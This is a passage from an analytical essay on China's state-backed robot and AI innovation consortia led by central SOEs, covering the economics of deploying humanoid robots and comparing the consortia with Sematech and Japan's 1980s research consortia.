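Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) describes an industry moving quickly from the laboratory to real use. Exhibitors at the August conference wanted to give that impression. At UBTech's stand, about ten humanoids lifted, stacked and sorted goods together, according to Xinhua's *Robot conference spotlights commercial push for China's robot sector* (2026). 郭, 张 and 吉 (2026) also found that robots used to compete on flashy movements but now competed on practical tasks.

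A practical task at an exhibition stand is still a demonstration. The exhibitor chooses the boxes the robot handles and the lighting, and can have an engineer ready to help. MERICS cautions that robots in impressive videos are often following a program or controlled by a remote operator.

The most informative result from the conference came from X Square Robot, which had two arms sorting parcels of random size, shape and weight. China Securities Journal reported that the arms worked fully autonomously and reached 1,816 parcels an hour, or about one every two seconds. That is fast enough to be useful in a warehouse, but it was a peak speed, and the report gave no error rate. At that speed, a 1% error rate would mean about 18 mistakes an hour, and a 20% error rate about 363.

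The online retailer JD.com, which has more than 3,600 warehouses, began opening some of its operations to robot makers in 2025. Zheng Xiaodan, who runs its retail division's embodied intelligence business, told China Securities Journal that the robots still needed to work faster and more accurately, and that JD was testing and adjusting them.

UBTech's Walker S2 has reached factories of BYD, Geely, FAW-Audi and Foxconn, according to 中国电子报's *制造老兵vs科技新锐* (2026). The newspaper called this work 实训 (practical training), the same term MIIT and SASAC use for their trials. The robots still seem to be training rather than doing a worker's full job. MERICS reported that UBTech's humanoids in car plants did limited tasks such as quality checks and sorting, and quoted the company's founder as saying that humanoids in Chinese factories were only half as efficient as people.

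That estimate may already be out of date, but it shows how strongly efficiency affects the economics. Guotai Securities, a Chinese brokerage, calculated that a humanoid would pay for itself at a price of 160,000 yuan, assuming that it replaces a worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year and that buyers want their money back in two years. Industrial humanoids cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan.

| | Saving per year | Price that pays back in two years | Time to pay back 300,000 yuan |
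|---|---|---|---|
| As efficient as a person, one shift | 80,000 yuan | 160,000 yuan | 3.75 years |
| Half as efficient, one shift | 40,000 yuan | 80,000 yuan | 7.5 years |
| Half as efficient, two shifts | 80,000 yuan | 160,000 yuan | 3.75 years |

A robot that can work two shifts therefore makes up for being slow. The calculation leaves out repairs, electricity and supervision, and supervision could easily cost the most. Suppose a robot moves 300 boxes an hour and a person needs two minutes to sort out each failure. At 80% success, one robot would need two full-time helpers, while at 99% one helper could look after ten robots.

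A grid company might use a robot on live power lines even if it is slow and expensive, because it keeps workers out of danger. This is a good reason for the consortium to focus on dangerous jobs, although a robot's failure in such work can also do more damage than dropping a parcel.

### The December upgrade

On December 2 SASAC launched an "upgrade" of its innovation consortia for the 15th Five-Year Plan period. It has organised the consortia in four batches since 2019, and 27 central SOEs lead the current 32. Science and Technology Daily reported that they have more than 1,200 participants and over 1,600 tasks in total. The average consortium has about 38 participants and 50 tasks, so the robot consortium, with over 100 members, is unusually large.

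The nine consortia in the fourth batch cover fields including robots, quantum technology, low-carbon power and the "low-altitude economy" (drones and other low-flying aircraft). SASAC presented them as new in December, but its chairman, Cheng Fubo, had already counted 32 consortia in early October. Some or all of the nine had therefore probably started work earlier, as the robot consortium had.

SASAC wants to change what the consortia do, how members work together and how it supervises them. According to National Business Daily, Cheng asked the consortia to help with major national projects, bring in more suppliers and customers, and run shared sites for pilot testing. Members are supposed to share costs and risks as well as benefits. The lead enterprise will answer for the whole consortium, so China North Industries Group would have to explain a lack of progress on robots even if a partner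 caused it.

The consortia must write plans that run to 2030, but SASAC has not published its overall goals for that year or explained how the stricter evaluation will work. If SASAC counts completed tasks, lead enterprises will prefer easy ones. For robots, a better measure would be how many hours a machine works in a real workplace before a person has to step in.

In 2027 SASAC plans to test AI-driven research methods in the consortia, approve urgent projects faster and direct some research money to young scientists. China Energy Investment, a central SOE, has already used AI in research with the University of Science and Technology of China. According to China Daily's *SOEs to strengthen scientific innovation* (2026), they made developing a catalyst for producing synthetic fuel a hundred times more efficient. State television attributed the gain to an "intelligent scientist" platform.

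*形“联”神契* (欧阳, 崔 and 解, 2026), a review of research on innovation consortia, found that scholars had no agreed definition of the term and that some definitions contradicted each other. SASAC's own version is at least clearer, because it gives one organisation overall responsibility.

### Selling research and signing contracts

China Energy Investment also leads a consortium for commercialising research, which started on May 30, 2026. It is meant to help central SOEs turn finished research into products, whereas the robot consortium is supposed to develop new technology. Xinhua reported that the commercialisation consortium has ten main projects, including one to build up valuable patents and another to create an online platform that matches inventions with companies and investors. Most of the projects Xinhua named are services rather than products.

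The consortium includes 103 central SOEs, which must be all or nearly all of them. In October it began sharing resources with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's largest research organisation. State television's *资源对接共享* (2026) reported that the academy would offer 100,000 patents and more than 3,300 research results. In return, central SOEs would open over 400 pilot-testing platforms and more than 1,000 application scenarios to researchers. A laboratory with a new robot joint could in principle use this arrangement to find a factory willing to test it. Neither side has reported how many matches have led to a product.

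SASAC and the academy also signed four cooperation agreements and 14 contracts for major projects at their annual meeting on October 8, in fields including robotics. China Daily did not describe the robotics work. In the year up to the meeting, 64 research institutes had signed 420 agreements with subsidiaries of 57 central SOEs. These were worth more than 11 billion yuan in total, an average of about 26 million yuan each. The total is roughly 1% of central SOEs' annual R&D spending.

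| Arrangement | Main purpose | Who is responsible | Known scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot innovation consortium | Develop robot technology | China North Industries Group | More than 100 organizations |
| June trial programme | Get robots working in real workplaces | A team for each workplace | At least 10 workplaces per participating central SOE and 20 per region |
| Commercialisation consortium | Turn finished research into products | China Energy Investment | 103 central SOEs |
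| Agreements with research institutes, 2026 | Carry out particular joint projects | The institutes and companies that sign | 420 agreements, over 11 billion yuan |

Of the four, only the agreements have a published sum of money. A contract can also specify who does the work and what happens if they fail, which consortium membership alone does not do. Contracts and consortia can support each other, and 28 of the academy's institutes already take part in 14 of the innovation consortia. But SASAC and the academy are still refining the rules on who owns intellectual property and who bears the risk.

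## What earlier industry research consortia achieved

Companies were pooling research long before SASAC encouraged them to. The two best-studied cases are Sematech, a group of American chip makers, and the consortia that Japan's government sponsored in the 1980s and early 1990s. Members seem to have gained from both, but the gains economists can measure with confidence are modest.

### Why rivals might do research together

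Suppose two steelmakers each want software that predicts equipment failures. It costs 100 million yuan to develop and would save each of them 160 million. If each develops its own, they spend 200 million in total on the same work, and each has a net gain of 60 million. If they split the cost of one project, each has a net gain of 110 million.

A consortium can also enable research that neither company would do alone. Suppose the software would save each steelmaker only 80 million, and its developer couldn't keep it secret because engineers change jobs and suppliers serve both companies. A steelmaker that paid the full 100 million would lose 20 million, while its rival would gain 80 million without paying, so neither would develop the software alone. If they split the cost equally, each would gain 30 million. Economists call knowledge that spreads to other companies in this way a spillover.

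### Why members hold back

The same leak gives each company a reason to let the other one pay. In this example, a project with half the money delivers half the savings, and each steelmaker decides for itself whether to contribute its 50 million.

| | B contributes | B contributes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | Each gains 30 million | A loses 10 million, B gains 40 million |
| **A contributes nothing** | A gains 40 million, B loses 10 million | Neither gains anything |

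Whatever B does, A is 10 million better off contributing nothing, and the same is true for B. Compulsory dues are one way to stop this free riding, and a subsidy is another. If the government matched every yuan, A's 50 million would buy 100 million of research and save A 80 million, so A would contribute even if B didn't.

Neither solution works as well for ideas as for money, because a member can pay its dues in full and still withhold its best engineers and most promising results from the consortium.

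Competition can also discourage companies from joining. If the two steelmakers compete hard on price, they might have to pass on 60 million of each 80 million saving to their customers. Each would keep 20 million, less than its share of the cost, so neither would join. Yet the total savings, including the customers' share, would exceed the project's cost by 60 million. Companies that do research together may also compete less, because they have less reason to race each other to a discovery and can discuss prices when they meet.

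### Sematech

Fourteen American chip makers, including Intel and IBM, founded Sematech in 1987, when they were losing market share to Japanese rivals. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) describes how Sematech dealt with free riding by requiring members to pay 1% of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. The Defense Department paid just under half of the annual budget of roughly $200 million. Members also lent Sematech about 220 of its 400 technical staff, for stays of 6 to 30 months at its Texas site.

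Sematech worked on manufacturing methods and equipment. It didn't design chips and could not sell them, so members cooperated on production while still competing on products. At first, equipment makers that developed products with Sematech's help had to wait a year before selling them to non-members. Sematech suspended this rule in 1991 after strong criticism from outsiders.

The dues were hard on small companies. A company with chip sales of $50 million would have paid 2% of that in dues, while one with sales of $3 billion would have paid only 0.5%. Executives at smaller firms said they couldn't afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year.

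Irwin and Klenow estimated Sematech's effect by comparing members' R&D spending with that of other American chip companies between 1970 and 1993, allowing for lasting differences between companies and for industry-wide changes from year to year. They found that membership reduced a company's R&D spending by 1.0% to 1.8% of its sales. A reduction of 1.4% of sales comes to about $300 million a year, or 9% of the industry's R&D spending.

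A fall in members' research spending may be a sign that Sematech succeeded, because it suggests that they stopped duplicating each other's work. If Sematech had mainly got companies to do research they would otherwise have left to others, their spending should have risen, by up to $100 million a year.

Irwin and Klenow's model shows how this could pay. They treat a member's useful research as the sum of two parts:

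useful research = own research + θ × everything the consortium spends

Here θ is the amount of in-house research that one dollar of consortium research can replace. With 14 equal members and the government matching their dues in full, each dollar of dues gave a member access to $28 of Sematech's research. Members paid 1% of sales in dues and their total R&D still fell by about 1.4% of sales, so they must have cut their own research by 2.4% of sales. This implies a θ of 2.4 ÷ 28, or about 0.09, which means that each dollar of Sematech's research replaced about 9 cents of each member's own. Each dollar of dues replaced $2.40 because it gave access to so much shared research.

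Without the subsidy, a dollar of dues would have replaced about $1.20, so on these assumptions the companies would still have gained. This weakens the case for public money. Irwin and Klenow argue more generally that companies don't need a subsidy to save themselves money.

The estimate comes from a sample of 71 companies that included only six of the 14 founders, because Irwin and Klenow left out firms such as IBM whose main business wasn't chips. Companies also chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the method missed. *SEMATECH Revisited*, a 2003 assessment, calls the effect small and only marginally significant. That seems a little harsh, since most of Irwin and Klenow's estimates are about three times their standard errors, but the small number of members in the sample is a weakness.

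The effects on profits, investment and productivity are much less clear. American chip makers recovered after 1987, but the dollar had also fallen, Washington had made a chip trade agreement with Japan, and demand had shifted from memory chips towards microprocessors. Irwin and Klenow could not separate Sematech's contribution from these changes.

In 1989 Sematech spent under $30 million on projects with equipment makers. By 1991 it was spending more than half its budget on them. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that it had strayed from its original purpose of developing better ways to make chips.

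### Japan's government-sponsored consortia

In a larger sample from Japan, Branstetter and Sakakibara (*Japanese Research Consortia*, 1997) found that companies that often took part in government-sponsored consortia spent more on research and got more out of it, partly because knowledge spread among members. The higher spending contrasts with the result for Sematech and suggests that some consortia add to companies' own research while others replace it.

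Their later study, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), examines which designs did best among about 145 consortia that started between 1980 and 1992. Officials at the Japanese patent office matched each consortium's goals to classes of patents. Branstetter and Sakakibara then compared members' patents in those classes with those of similar non-members, before and after the consortium began. This comparison matters because governments tend to choose promising fields, where patents would have increased anyway.

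Members did pull ahead, but in the strictest comparison the gain was only about 5%, measured in US patents. Because of the trouble and expense, Japanese companies usually sought US patents only for their better ideas, so these patents are a rough guide to quality.

Members' lead shrank between the fourth and eighth years, when many consortia were ending, and then grew again. Until 1990 the government generally assigned patents from joint research to the consortium rather than to the company that made the discovery. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that members held back useful discoveries until the consortium was over, although companies may also have needed time to build on what they had learned. Interviews suggest that companies also held back by often running their own parallel projects when a technology looked profitable.

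Several features of a consortium could plausibly affect its results:

- **Similar technology helped.** Consortia did better when members already held patents in the same fields. A typical step up in similarity (one standard deviation) went with roughly 10% to 14% more patents.
- **Selling the same products probably hurt**, but this result disappeared in the strictest tests.
- **Basic research did better** than research close to a finished product, perhaps because members had less to lose by sharing it.
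- **Central control made no clear difference.** Consortia with a tightly managed central programme did about as well as looser ones.
- **Extra money made little difference**, although Branstetter and Sakakibara had only rough figures for what each company spent.

The best partners were therefore companies that worked on similar technical problems but sold to different customers. A grid company and a railway that both want AI to find cracks in metal would fit this description.

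### How well Chinese state firms turn research into results

A consortium of central SOEs also depends on how good its members are at research, and here the evidence conflicts.

China's annual survey of industrial enterprises, combined with patent records for 2005 to 2007, shows that state-controlled firms obtained 2.2 patents for every 10 million yuan of R&D, compared with 6.5 for private Chinese firms and 7.6 for foreign-invested firms. The gap also exists among the largest firms, so size alone doesn't explain it. Smaller state firms received much larger subsidies relative to their sales than private firms did.

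*State Ownership and Corporate Innovation Efficiency*, by contrast, finds that state firms, especially those under the central government, obtain substantially more patents per yuan of R&D than other firms. Lo and Gao (2021) also found that state-owned companies tended to be more innovative than others in a sample of listed companies from 2007 to 2018.

Differences between the samples may explain much of the disagreement. The industrial survey combines central SOEs with many companies owned by cities and provinces, some of them quite small. Listed companies are larger and usually better run. The survey figures are also about 20 years old. They are a reason to doubt state firms' research in general, but they are weak evidence about State Grid or China Mobile today.

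Patents per yuan is an awkward measure. SASAC counts research spending in a company's favour, so the company has a reason to classify as much of its spending as possible as research. Doing so would lower its patents per yuan even if its research stayed the same.

Patent counts can also mislead. According to *Losses from Trade* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2022), InnoCom, China's largest subsidy programme for industrial innovation, appears to have increased the number of patents and lowered their quality. Part of the problem is that firms outside the programme can produce weak patents and sell them to firms that qualify for the subsidy. Using a survey of Chinese employers and employees, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2019) found that innovation subsidies went disproportionately to state-owned and politically connected firms. Recipients obtained more patents in China and were more likely to introduce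 new products, but didn't necessarily obtain more patents abroad.

A lot of AI work never appears in patents. A steelmaker that trains a furnace model on its own workers' labels may patent nothing, because a patent would show competitors how the system works.

### Studies of Chinese consortia

Many studies discuss China's innovation consortia, but few measure their effect. 欧阳, 崔 and 解 reviewed 80 papers and found mostly case studies and theory. *创新联合体推动智能网联汽车“四链”融合* (2026), for example, examines two consortia for connected vehicles, one of them Huawei's. Case studies like this can show how members divide the work, but not what they would have achieved without a consortium.

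Some papers in the review use statistics to link consortia to more patents at small technology companies, and to link broader and deeper cooperation to better results at lead enterprises. They also report that government subsidies weakened the benefit of cooperation for lead enterprises. Other papers use game theory to argue that very generous subsidies encourage members to take the money and contribute little.

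*Identification and Verification of Influencing Factors on the Level of Innovation Consortium* (徐 and 肖, 2026) has the largest dataset. It collected public information on 1,734 Chinese consortia and analysed the 356 that had listed companies as members, using an algorithm to rank factors by how well they predicted how developed a consortium was. Skilled researchers and a strong local industry ranked highest, and the consortium's internal rules ranked much lower. The ranking does not show which factors led to inventions or sales.

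Two studies come closer to measuring effects, though neither is about innovation consortia. In *民企—国企战略联盟与民营企业关键核心技术创新*, 杜 and 狄 (2025) found that listed private companies that formed alliances with state firms produced more innovation in core technologies, especially when the alliance was for research. The benefit was larger than when state investors only bought shares in a private company, or when private companies allied with other non-state firms. This is encouraging for a consortium that mixes state and private members. But state firms probably pick capable partners, some of which would have done well anyway.

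*国家制造业创新中心对先进制造业企业关键核心技术突破的影响研究* (冯, 邹 and colleagues, 2026) studied national manufacturing innovation centres, which are shared research centres for particular industries. It used data on listed manufacturers from 2014 to 2023 and a before-and-after comparison like the one in the Japanese study. The centres increased innovation in core technologies, more so at non-state firms. If the same holds for consortia, SASAC would gain more by letting private companies do much of the research than by keeping most of it within central SOEs.

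### How the February consortium compares

| | Sematech | Japanese consortia, 1980–1992 | February consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 14 American chip makers at the start | Companies, often with complementary skills | Central SOEs, private companies, universities and research institutes |
| Funding | About $200 million a year, just under half from the government | Members and usually the government, with an average total budget of 9.6 billion yen | Not disclosed |
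| Scope | Chip manufacturing | A specific set of technologies for each consortium | Five areas, from datasets to finance |
| Competition among members | Strong | Often limited | Probably varies widely |
| Evaluation | Government auditors and outside economists | Outside economists, using patents | None announced |

The February consortium's membership has some advantages. Many central SOEs work in different industries, so they can share a method for inspecting equipment without helping a competitor. Universities are well suited to the kind of basic research that did best in Japan. But some likely members compete directly, such as the telecoms operators, which sell the same AI services, and robot makers, which want the same customers. These members will probably hold back their most valuable work.

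Money made little difference in Japan, so the lack of a published budget is less worrying than the absence of any known dues or required contributions. Without these, each member can wait for the others to provide the data and engineers.

The February consortium's broad scope could also cause disputes. Sematech's members quarrelled over how to spend the money even though they shared one industry and a fairly clear task. The February consortium's five areas are so broad that a bank, a robot maker and a grid company could each want something different from it. Its members could avoid such disputes by working in small groups, as the Japanese companies did, with each group taking on one problem.

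Sematech's members could leave with two years' notice, and the other members and the government could tell from the three departures that something was wrong. Central SOEs can't leave as freely, so their continued membership would be weak evidence that the consortium is useful. Private members' decisions to stay or leave would be better evidence if they were published.

The biggest difference from the earlier consortia is in evaluation. Congress initially committed money to Sematech for only five years, so supporters had to make their case again. SASAC has promised stricter assessment of its innovation consortia, but has announced no such assessment for this one. The consortium for commercialising research at least has dated goals. People's Daily reported that it aims to be running smoothly by the end of 2026, fully mature by 2028 and "world-class" by 2030, though it would be hard to show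 that it had missed the last goal. Outsiders could repeat the Japanese patent study in China, but they would need a list of members, a starting date and a set of technical goals.

### If the aim is to spread AI

Supporters could reply that the comparison is unfair because Sematech and the Japanese consortia existed to do research, while the February consortium may exist mainly to get AI into power stations and factories. In that case, its patent count would be a poor measure of its success.

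The reply is largely right. Of the five areas Xinhua listed, only core technologies is clearly about research. Application scenarios are about use, and datasets, coordination and finance can support use as much as invention. Copying a proven system, as Baosteel has done with its blast-furnace model, can also be worth more than inventing a new one.

However, the economic problems remain the same. The first company to try a new system bears the cost of its mistakes, while the others can wait and copy what works. A consortium could help by sharing the cost of early trials, or by requiring members to report their failures as well as their successes. Companies would still have little reason to share their best models with rivals. Executives said Sematech's technology spread most easily through direct contact between people, which suggests that lending engineers to other members might spread technology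 better than publishing a list of model projects.

A consortium for spreading AI also needs a measure of success, though a different one. SASAC mostly reports counts, which are not reliable enough. In December 2025, according to Science and Technology Daily, it said central SOEs had created nearly 1,000 AI application scenarios in 16 industries. In July 2026 the figure was "more than 800". SASAC probably changed what it counts or how it rounds, since companies are unlikely to have abandoned over a hundred projects in seven months.

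A better test would follow particular systems from plant to plant. Suppose that 10% of members' plants use AI inspection when the consortium starts and 30% do two years later. If use at similar plants outside the consortium rises from 10% to 25% over the same period, the consortium accounts for at most 5 percentage points of its members' 20-point increase. The other 15 would have happened anyway, as AI became cheaper and better.

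If most central SOEs belong to the consortium, it may be difficult to find similar plants outside it for comparison. SASAC could instead introduce a system at some plants a year before others and compare the two groups during that year. It would also need to record whether the plants still used the system after a year, what it cost to run and how much it saved, since managers under pressure to adopt AI can install a system that nobody uses.
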